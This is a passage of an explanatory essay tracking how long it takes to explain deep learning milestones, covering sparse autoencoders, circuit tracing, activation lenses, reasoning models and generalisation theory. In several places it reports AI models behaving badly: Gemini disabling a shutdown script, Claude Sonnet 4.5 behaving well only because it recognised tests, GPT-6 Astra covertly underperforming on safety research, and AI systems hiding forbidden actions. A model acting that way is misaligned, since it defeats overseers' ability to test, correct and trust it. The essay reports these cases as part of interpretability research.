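Modular addition was quick to explain mainly because of the task. Researchers could test the network on every possible input, retrain it with little compute, and recognise its algorithm from school trigonometry. Even so, Nanda and colleagues say the analysis took a lot of manual work, and the approach has been harder to extend than the first success suggested. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed a general version for other operations, such as combining permutations (reorderings of a list). But according to McCracken and colleagues, a later study of networks trained in the same way on permutations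 found a different algorithm. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) adds that some modular operations have no neat formula to look for. In February 2026, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* was still working out why training finds the circular solution. Nobody knows in advance what the right algorithm for recognising a leopard or judging a Go position would look like, so there is little reason to expect a one-year lag for those tasks.

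Emergent misalignment shows that a large model's behaviour can be explained quickly. OpenAI's researchers already had sparse autoencoders, steering and a set of test questions, and they could look inside the model. But they had to explain only what had changed between two nearly identical versions of GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues call this a relatively straightforward case, since the bad behaviour was already known, easy to detect and the result of brief fine-tuning. The same speed seems plausible for other side effects of fine-tuning. It is less likely for a whole capability such as GPT-3's in-context learning, which formed during the main training run, because researchers have no nearly identical model that lacks it. Even a complete explanation of why GPT-4o began giving malicious answers could take for granted its ability to understand the question and write fluently.

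## Large commercial language models since ChatGPT (2022)

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human ratings of its answers. It would attempt almost any written request, from fixing a program to drafting a condolence letter. The start date is more debatable than AlexNet's because no contest result marks this milestone. InstructGPT, an earlier model trained in much the same way, had some of the same abilities in January 2022, and starting there would add ten months to the lags below.

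OpenAI has not released the weights of the model behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic and Google keep those of Claude and Gemini secret too. Most explanations of commercial models therefore come from researchers inside the companies. Their problem was harder than tracing induction heads, because about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights are in its MLPs, and the neurons there looked polysemantic. (Cammarata's audit now disputes this, but few researchers did in 2023.)

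### Splitting activations into features

If a network stores more features than it has neurons, researchers need some way to separate them. The sparse autoencoder, which OpenAI used to find GPT-4o's "toxic persona", is a small extra network that learns to copy activations through a very wide middle layer. For an activation vector $x$ it computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

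where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in $f$ is the strength of one feature, and each column of $W_d$ is an arrow of length 1 that gives the feature's direction. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the copying error. The second grows with the total strength of the active features, so training favours descriptions that use only a few.

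Two neurons can store three features as arrows 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, so that $x = (1, 0)$, strengths of 1, 0 and 0 reproduce $x$ perfectly, but so do strengths of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, because the three arrows cancel out when added in equal amounts. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the first description has a loss of 0.10 and the second 0.25, so training favors the first, which is also the true one. Strengths of 0.95, 0 and 0 give an even lower loss of 0.0975. Autoencoders of this type therefore tend to understate how strong a feature is, and later designs include changes meant to correct this.

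No one tells the autoencoder what to look for. Researchers name the features afterwards by reading the passages that activate them.

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used autoencoders to study a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They focused on an autoencoder with 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. When the researchers held this feature at a high value, the model wrote Arabic. A rater also scored neurons and features for interpretability without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, and the median feature scored 12.

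Seven months later, the same group applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues extracted up to 34 million features from the model's middle layer. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. The best-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the autoencoder had learned from text alone. When the researchers set this feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge.

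This is grade 2 evidence for a commercial model, a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. But the inventory was missing many features. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Even a complete inventory wouldn't explain how Claude gets from a question to an answer.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers began to connect features into circuits. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues described the method in *Circuit Tracing*. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

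They first replaced the MLPs with a transcoder. Like an autoencoder, a transcoder uses features that are mostly inactive, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of copying an activation. In their version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The replacement for Haiku had 30 million features. Such replacements are only approximate. In an 18-layer test model, the best one chose the same next token as the original for about half of the prompts.

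For each prompt, the researchers then fixed the attention weights at the values they had in the original run and added a correction for the transcoder's errors. Under these conditions a feature's input is a weighted sum of the activations of earlier features, and the contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ the weight between the two. The largest contributions form a graph from the prompt to the answer. It describes the replacement, so the researchers checked it by changing features in the original model and comparing the effects with those that the graph predicted.

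Given "36+59=", Haiku answers 95. The graph shows two calculations side by side:

1. Some features register the exact last digits, 6 and 9. Others register only rough sizes, about 36 and about 60.
2. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates features for sums that end in 5.
3. Meanwhile, the rough sizes activate features for a sum of around 92.
4. Later features combine the two results. A number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

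The researchers plotted the features' activity for all pairs of numbers up to 99, and the patterns matched these descriptions. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in texts without a plus sign, for example where Haiku had to calculate a publication year from a journal's volume number. But when a user asks Haiku how it added 36 and 59, it describes the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

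Haiku's rhyming was a bigger surprise to Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, who had expected it to improvise until it needed a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

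The addition account qualifies as grade 3, but it doesn't explain why a head attends to one number and not another, because the method takes the attention weights as given. The researchers estimated that the method gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it explained only a small part of what Haiku was doing. Reading one graph took a few hours for a prompt of a few dozen words, so explaining a long conversation by hand would be impractical.

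### The trouble with sparse autoencoders

Doubts about the features themselves had been growing since 2024. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the real activations at one layer with an autoencoder's copy usually made a model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Tracing circuits requires such copies at many layers, so the errors could add up. Nanda agreed with the point but warned that converting lost accuracy into computation is difficult.

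The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders from different starting weights on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, an open model (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, January 2025). Autoencoders with 131,000 features each had only about 30% of them in common. Each autoencoder may find a different part of a much larger set of real features. Or many features may be products of the autoencoder, in which case they fail Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement that an explanation refer to things really present in the network. In the same month, Heap, Lawson and colleagues reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* that the usual automated scores for interpretability were similar for trained and random networks, so a high score alone does not show that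 a feature reflects something the network learned.

The most influential setback came from Google DeepMind, which had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. They expected autoencoder features to generalise better to jailbreaks (requests disguised to get past a chatbot's safeguards) than raw activations would, because a detector based on a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on incidental patterns in the training examples.

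| Detector | Ordinary harmful requests | Unfamiliar jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw activations | nearly perfect | nearly perfect |
| One autoencoder feature | failed to fit even the training examples | much worse |
| About 20 autoencoder features | good | distinctly worse |

Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the autoencoder's copy of the activations also did worse on jailbreaks than one trained on the originals, so the copy had lost relevant information. A month earlier, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues had run a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and found that autoencoder features gave no consistent advantage over simpler methods across 113 datasets, including ones with few examples or wrong labels.

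These tests measure usefulness, and an accurate description of a model's internals could still be less useful for a given task than another method. But the DeepMind researchers' prediction had followed naturally from the theory, and they cut back their work on autoencoders because it failed. Others continued, including Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), who developed an autoencoder for whole turns of a conversation in *Circuits Updates*.

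### Two teams change their aim

DeepMind's team went further in December 2025, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team would now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on a "proxy task", a test on today's models that stands in for the real goal. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, summed up Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

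The researchers gave two kinds of reason. AI was advancing quickly, which created urgent problems that could be studied directly. The field's practical successes had also come from very incomplete understanding, and a nearly full account of a network still seemed far off. The researchers also thought they had fooled themselves. For much of 2024 they had reduced their autoencoders' copying error without knowing how low it needed to be, and they learned more once they tested the features on tasks.

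Their main example was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model never misbehaved in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, because it had become better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The team did not need to know how Sonnet recognises a test, and autoencoder features worked no better than the simpler direction. In another case, DeepMind's Gemini sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down. DeepMind's researchers read its written reasoning, suspected that two of its instructions conflicted, and stated in the prompt that shutdown came first. Gemini then always complied, so the researchers investigated no further.

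Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now prioritizes research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with studies of what he calls model cognition at other levels of detail.

His reasons are more specific than DeepMind's. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems without writing out its steps than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic therefore wants tools that inspect activations directly.

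Both teams can study leading models that outsiders can't, so their choice probably delays any explanation of how such a model works as a whole. Neither team says the original goal is impossible. DeepMind's researchers say some researchers should keep pursuing it, but they think too many people already do because they enjoy it. Barez and colleagues list the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six orientations in current research.

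### The case for understanding everything

Some researchers think the pragmatic turn is a mistake. A reader who replied to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that anyone can plan an important discovery from its expected uses, and imagined Newton having to forecast the benefits of mechanics before inventing it. *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay, objects to practical tests that compare methods for looking inside a model, which take a lot of effort, with easier methods that don't look inside at all. It argues that, over time, the field keeps whatever wins those comparisons and drops whatever would have led to understanding.

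This is a fair worry about work that needs decades, but a less persuasive defence of sparse autoencoders, because a method that reveals how a network works should eventually outperform other methods in some comparisons. Researchers who aim for full understanding need better evidence that it is feasible, and OpenAI made the most substantial attempt to provide that evidence.

Leo Gao and colleagues (November 2025), in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, stopped trying to untangle ordinary models and trained less tangled ones. They forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand in the sparsest models, so that each neuron had only a few connections. Then they searched for the smallest part of the network that could do a simple programming task. One task was to close a piece of Python text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that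 opened it:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any quotation mark. A second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text.
3. The sign of the copied signal determines which mark the model writes.

This circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. It still worked when the researchers replaced the rest of the model's activity with averages, and the model failed when they removed the circuit. Across their tasks, circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same accuracy.

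The explanation is clearer than any produced for Claude, but it describes a model that OpenAI built to be explainable, as a substitute for an ordinary one. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability, so nobody will train a leading chatbot this way soon. The following month, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao argued that the ambitious programme was still viable, despite claims that it had failed.

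Researchers can also study a model's own neurons, which need no extra training to find and do not change with an autoencoder's random seed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on practical tasks in open models. Single neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. They detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped show that most of the tested "unlearning" methods, meant to delete dangerous knowledge from a model, seem to hide it instead. This is a modest practical success of the kind DeepMind asked for.

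### Reading activations as words

The new tools of 2026 translate activations into ordinary language. Their simplest predecessor, the logit lens, takes a middle layer's activations and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's activations into scores for each possible next token. It works badly if the middle layers represent information differently from the last layer.

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, corrects for this. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change, here of how much each number in the final activations changes when a number at an earlier layer $\ell$ changes. The rates differ from text to text, so the lens averages them over many token positions. In simplified form, the scores are

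$$\text{scores} = W_U\, \bar{J}_\ell\, h_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$, $\bar{J}_\ell$ the average Jacobian and $W_U$ the usual final step. Suppose that raising one number at layer 20 by 1 typically raises the later score for "spider" by 0.5 and the score for "web" by 0.1. If that number is now 4, it adds 2.0 to "spider" and 0.4 to "web". For a question about how many legs a web-spinning animal has, a good lens would show "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer.

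Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the contents of this lens to the small part of human brain activity that people can describe and deliberately use. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduced a small example on an open model, adds that the finding does not show whether Claude has experiences.

The lens already has a second version. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some token positions contribute mostly noise to the average used in the first version. They sorted activations into clusters, computed a Jacobian for each cluster and learned how to weight them, which in practice meant discarding the bad clusters. In their tests, the new lens revealed intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the first.

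A lens can return only single tokens. Sparse autoencoders have a similar limitation because someone has to work out what each feature means, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents that as the reason for a tool that writes prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The first receives an activation vector $h$ and writes a few paragraphs about it. The second, which sees only those paragraphs, tries to reconstruct $h$ as $\hat{h}$. Training rewards the pair for a small error, and the researchers report the share of variation explained,

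$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The copies began by learning to summarise the text that had produced each activation, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Nothing in this procedure requires the paragraphs to be true. A penalty for straying too far from normal text keeps them readable, but they contain false details. For example, the description of a passage about a historical dynasty might mention a king who does not appear in the passage. The general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true.

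Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the rhyme about the carrot to test whether the descriptions identify something that influences the model. At the line break, the description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and had the second copy turn both versions of the description into activations. When they added the difference between the two to Opus's own activations, it ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

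The descriptions also helped researchers find out why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. According to the descriptions, the model's activations represented the user as a non-native speaker well before the first foreign word. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

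### Does naming a thought explain it?

Even a fluent description of what an activation represents is only grade 1. The rhyme experiment reaches grade 2 because editing the description changed the poem roughly as predicted. It does not reach grade 3 because the paragraphs don't show how Opus selected "rabbit" from the words that rhyme with "grab it", or how a plan at the line break shapes the words between there and the rhyme.

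Research on the Sokoban agent shows the same difference more clearly. Bush and colleagues could read the agent's plan and replace it with another. Taufeeque and colleagues explained how the weights extend a plan from square to square, and only this explanation would let someone predict what happens on a board four times as wide.

Readings from many layers could narrow the gap. Suppose a lens shows "spider" at layer 20 and "eight" at layer 30, and changing "spider" to "ant" changes the answer to six. Researchers then know the order of the steps and have evidence that one leads to the other, though they still don't know how the model gets from "spider" to "eight". Knowing the steps and their order may be enough for a safety team that has to decide whether a model recognised a test.

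The natural-language reader also uses one opaque network to explain another. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and that the reader may invent the thoughts it is supposed to detect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues check important claims by other means, but each check uses up some of the time the tool was meant to save.

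### Reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in preview on 12 September 2024, should count as a separate milestone. It writes out long working before it answers, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make that working productive. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%, with one attempt at each. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of its comparable R1 model in January 2025, so outsiders could study a model of this kind.

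The working is part of the model's output, and as an explanation it can be as misleading as Haiku's story about carrying the 1. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to the right answer to questions (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time.

Researchers soon began studying how reasoning models work internally. In March 2025, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues found autoencoder features in a small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, and showed that strengthening some of them produced longer reasoning (*I Have Covered All the Bases Here*). In July, Ward and colleagues traced backtracking, in which a model stops and reconsiders a step, to a direction in the model's activations that existed before the reasoning training (*Reasoning-Finetuning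 Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*). Adding this direction caused backtracking in the reasoning model but not in the base model.

The best explanation so far builds on that idea. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (October 2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues proposed that training a model to reason mostly teaches it when to use skills it already has. They found directions in ordinary models' activations for steps such as checking a result or trying another approach. Then, as an ordinary model solved mathematics problems, they used a reasoning model's activations to choose which direction to add at each point. The ordinary model closed up to 91% of the accuracy gap with the reasoning model, with no change to its weights and with directions added at only 12% of tokens.

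This is strong grade 2 evidence that many of the skills existed before the training. But the reasoning model still determined when to use them, which on this account is what the training teaches. Nobody has shown how it identifies steps that need checking. The 91% figure is also the best result, and it comes from problems much easier than those that made o1 famous.

Newer reasoning models continue to behave in ways that researchers have not fully explained. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. The company did not find the exact cause.

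### The lag for chatbots and reasoning models

| Milestone and grade | Explanation | Network explained | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, grades 1 and 2 | Templeton and colleagues | substitute (Claude 3 Sonnet) | May 2024 | 1 year 6 months |
| ChatGPT, grade 3 | Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues | substitute (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | March 2025 | 2 years 4 months |
| ChatGPT, grade 4 | none | | | more than 4 years |
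| Reasoning models, grades 1 and 2 | Galichin and colleagues | substitute (imitator of R1) | March 2025 | 6 months |
| Reasoning models, grade 3 | none | | | more than 2 years 2 months |

The lag of 2 years 4 months is the most generous entry because it counts an explanation of two-digit addition. Pocket calculators have done such addition since the 1970s, whereas ChatGPT impressed people by following instructions it had never seen and writing a sensible page in reply. Nobody has given a tested, step-by-step account of how it does this, so by this stricter standard the lag began in November 2022 and has not ended.

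## Why training works: deep learning theory, steam engines and aspirin

Explaining how a trained network works doesn't explain why training produced it. Many settings of the weights fit the training examples equally well, and some are useless on new examples, yet training usually finds a good one. The stability of DQN's training was a small part of this puzzle.

The four grades rate explanations of a particular trained network, so they don't fit explanations of training. Each lag in this section ends at the first explanation that held up when tested.

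### Networks that can memorise noise

Statistical learning theory, the classical mathematics of learning from examples, can guarantee that a model will do about as well on new data as on its training examples. The guarantee depends on how many models the training could have chosen from. With $M$ candidates and $n$ examples, there is a probability of at least 95% that no candidate's error rates on the examples and on new data differ by more than

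$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln 40}{2n}}$$

For 1,000 candidates and 50,000 examples, this is about 0.01, or one percentage point. But an image classifier with 1.65 million weights of 32 bits each could be any of $2^{52.8\text{ million}}$ networks, for which the formula gives 19. Error rates can't differ by more than 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out. More refined versions replace the count with a measure of flexibility, but those fail for large networks too.

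One possible explanation was that training never gets near most of those networks, and so chooses from far fewer. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested this by training classifiers on 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, first with the real labels and then with random ones.

| Network | Labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
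|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | real | 100% | 85.8% |
| Small Inception | random | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | real | 100% | 76.1% |
| Small AlexNet | random | 99.8% | 9.9% |

The networks memorised the random labels with the same training settings and in only a small multiple of the usual time. A larger Inception network learned 95% of about a million random labels on ImageNet. Training would have failed at this if it could reach only a small set of networks. The usual precautions against memorising did not explain the good results on real labels either. The small Inception network got 89.1% of new images right when trained with randomly cropped images and weight decay, and 85.8% without them.

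Zhang and colleagues stated the puzzle clearly in November 2016, but it already applied to AlexNet, which had 50 weights for every training photograph.

### The second descent

Textbooks taught that the error on new data follows a U-shaped curve as models grow, because small models miss real patterns and large ones fit accidents of the training data. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) showed that the error can fall again beyond the U, a pattern called double descent. They used a simple network whose first layer is random and fixed, so that training sets only the $N$ weights of the second layer. When they trained it on 10,000 handwritten digits, the error on new digits fell as $N$ grew, then rose to a peak at $N$ = 10,000, where the network had just enough weights to fit every training digit exactly and was useless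 on new ones. With still more weights, the error fell below its earlier minimum.

Their explanation is that at the peak the network has to fit the data however it can, even if the fit is contorted. Beyond the peak many settings of the weights fit, and the method picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Extra weights allow a smaller sum. For example, a network with one input of 1 needs a weight of 1 to produce an output of 1. With four such inputs, it can use four weights of 0.25, which reduces the sum of squares from 1 to 0.25. Smaller weights tend to give smoother functions. In one illustration, two networks fitted the same ten points, and the one with 4,000 features drew a visibly smoother line than the one with 40. The overall size of the weights, suitably scaled, was 159 in the larger network and 695 in the smaller.

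Belkin and colleagues found the same shape in two-layer networks with all weights trained and in random forests, which average many decision trees. But they estimated that exactly fitting ImageNet's million photographs and thousand categories could take a billion weights. AlexNet had 60 million, which would put it in the range of the old U-shaped curve. Double descent therefore may not explain AlexNet, the network that made the question urgent. The classical guarantee doesn't explain it either, since Inception memorised most of ImageNet's labels after they were randomised, with far fewer than a billion weights.

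### When fitting errors does no harm

Real datasets contain wrong labels, and a network that fits all its examples fits those too. Work on benign overfitting explains why this can be nearly harmless. Suppose every example has, besides its useful properties, $k$ irrelevant ones that are randomly +1 or −1. One example's label is too high by $\varepsilon$. The smallest weights that absorb the error are $\varepsilon z_j/k$, where $z_j$ are that example's irrelevant properties. On the example itself they add up to exactly $\varepsilon$. On a new example with properties $z'_j$ they contribute

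$$\frac{\varepsilon}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} z_j z'_j$$

Most of these terms cancel, leaving about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{k}$, or 1% of the error if $k$ is 10,000. With $n$ such errors, the remainders add up to roughly $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/k}$, which is small only if there are many more irrelevant properties than examples.

In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) review results of this kind and describe the fitted function as a simple part that predicts well plus narrow spikes that pass through the noisy data points. Mathematicians have analysed this in detail for linear regression and for two-layer networks simplified so that the output depends linearly on the weights. These simplified networks hardly change their internal representations during training, so the results don't cover how networks learn features.

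Sterkenburg and colleagues identify a deeper gap in the newer accounts, which hold that training favours simple individual functions. They know of no theorem that connects that kind of simplicity with success on new data. The classical theorems showed that a limited set of models generalises, whatever the individual models look like. Simplicity also depends on how one describes a function. The family $\sin(\alpha x)$ has one adjustable number, yet it can fit any labelling of some arbitrarily large sets of points. It is also unclear why smooth functions are good at recognising leopards. Perhaps the world is simple in the right way, or people collect data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. Until someone shows which, the general puzzle is a censored case, still unexplained more than 14 years after AlexNet or ten after the random-label experiment.

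### Batch normalisation and the charge of alchemy

In February 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced a technique that most image networks soon used. *Batch Normalization* (2015) reported that it matched the best ImageNet classifier with 7% of the training steps. For each neuron, the technique takes the activations $a$ over a small batch of examples and rescales them using their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$:

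$$\hat{a} = \frac{a-\mu}{s}$$

Activations of 2, 4 and 6 become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. Two trainable numbers then stretch and shift the result.

Ioffe and Szegedy also argued that batch normalisation works by reducing what they called internal covariate shift. This shift occurs when training changes one layer, so the next layer receives different activations and has to adapt.

Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, attacked this explanation in December 2017 at the field's largest conference. He and Benjamin Recht were receiving an award for the random-features method, which Belkin's group later used to demonstrate double descent. Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. He conceded that alchemists had made real advances in metallurgy and glass-making, but said they had also believed they could turn lead into gold. Everyone used batch normalisation, and he asked for a theorem or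 an experiment showing that it reduced internal covariate shift, or that reducing the shift helped.

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He replied that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, and gave the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane as examples. He also thought the criticism was dangerous, since researchers had once neglected neural networks for over a decade because the networks lacked theoretical guarantees, even though they worked.

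Rahimi got his experiment five months later in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, by Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018). They added random noise after each normalisation and varied the noise's mean and spread at every step to create the shift that batch normalisation was meant to remove. The noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation and much better than one without it, although its activations were less stable than those of either. The same noise stopped the unnormalised network from training at all. The researchers also measured the shift by how much updates to earlier layers changed a layer's gradient, and found that normalisation often made it worse.

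Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that normalisation makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change. The gradient stays accurate over a longer distance, so training can take larger steps. Other ways of normalising had a similar smoothing effect and worked about as well, even though they made the activations' distributions less stable than they were without normalisation. This supports the new explanation, but less firmly than the noise experiment refutes the old one. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) accepted the refutation and proposed another explanation, that training benefits from adjusting a weight vector's length and direction separately.

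The lag for batch normalisation is therefore 3 years 3 months, ending in May 2018, although for most of that time there seemed to be no lag.

LeCun was right that demanding theory first would have delayed a useful technique. But Rahimi objected that people had repeated an untested explanation for years, and one fairly simple experiment showed that he had a point.

### Pictures made of patches

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. During training, the network receives pictures with added noise and learns to estimate the originals. The idea dates from 2015. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) made it competitive with other image generators and set a record on a standard collection of small photographs.

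A network that did this perfectly would never make anything new. For a noisy picture $x$, training pictures $x_i$ and noise of strength $\sigma$, the best possible estimate is, leaving out some rescaling,

$$\hat{x} = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \propto e^{-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Suppose the squared distances to two training pictures are 1 and 3. When $\sigma^2 = 1$, the nearer picture counts 2.7 times as much as the other. When $\sigma^2$ falls to 0.1, it counts about 22,000 times as much, and by the end the estimate is a copy of one training picture.

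In December 2024, Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli explained why real networks don't just copy their training pictures. Convolutional filters process only small patches and work the same way across the whole image. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* derives the best estimate possible under those two restrictions. For each pixel, the formula compares the surrounding patch with patches from anywhere in the training pictures. Different parts of the image can therefore follow different training pictures, producing a new mosaic in which neighbouring patches fit together.

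The formula uses no trained network, only a patch size chosen for each noise level. Given the same starting noise, it produced nearly the same pictures as trained convolutional networks, with a median $r^2$ (the share of variation explained) of about 0.9 or more on small images of digits, clothes and everyday objects. For networks with attention, which can connect distant parts of a picture, the median was about 0.75. The theory also explains the extra limbs familiar from generated pictures, since two distant patches can each contain a plausible arm.

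This gives a lag of 4 years 6 months. The evidence is unusually good because the theory predicts individual pictures, but it doesn't show that the trained weights carry out the same calculation. It also covers small networks, whereas commercial generators depend heavily on attention and follow written prompts.

### Is a general theory on its way?

Kamb and 13 other researchers argued in April 2026 that successes like this will accumulate into a theory. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* gives five lines of evidence, each with a large gap.

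| Evidence | Example | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified networks that mathematicians can solve | Networks with only linear steps learn the strongest patterns in the data first | A general solution for deep, nonlinear networks |
| Limits | Infinitely wide networks obey much simpler equations | Proof that real networks approximate them |
| Empirical laws | Loss falls as a power of computation, data and network size | A way to predict the exponent |
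| Theory of training settings | The best learning rate for a small network carries over to a large one | A full account of why this works at ordinary widths |
| Universal behaviour | Different diffusion networks turn the same noise into nearly the same picture | An agreed way to measure similarity inside networks |

One of the empirical laws shows what such a theory can do. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature $\lambda$, the loss is $\lambda x^2/2$, and a training step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

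$$x \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,x$$

With step size $\eta = 0.1$ and curvature $\lambda = 19$, each step multiplies $x$ by −0.9, so $x$ swings from side to side and settles. With $\lambda = 21$, the factor is −1.1 and the swings grow. They start to grow when $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, which is 20 here. When researchers train real networks on all the data at once, the greatest curvature typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and stays there. Theorists have explained that it stays there because growing swings push the weights towards flatter regions, but they can explain why it rises in the first place only for simplified networks.

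The proposed theory would predict averages, such as a network's final loss and the broad shape of its internal representations, and would replace much of the trial and error in choosing settings. It would not describe every weight, and by itself it would be too low-level to explain what a feature means. Even if it succeeded completely, most of the milestones in the earlier sections would still be waiting for an explanation.

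The 14 researchers dispute the claim that decades of failure show theory to be impossible. They argue that the systems worth explaining are recent, that experiments on them are cheap, and that other major sciences also took decades. They admit that large language models will be hard to explain, but point out that partial theories are already useful. Another objection is that AI will work out the theory before people do. The researchers respond with a forecast about AI rather than an argument about theory, saying they doubt that AI will do so suddenly and alone.

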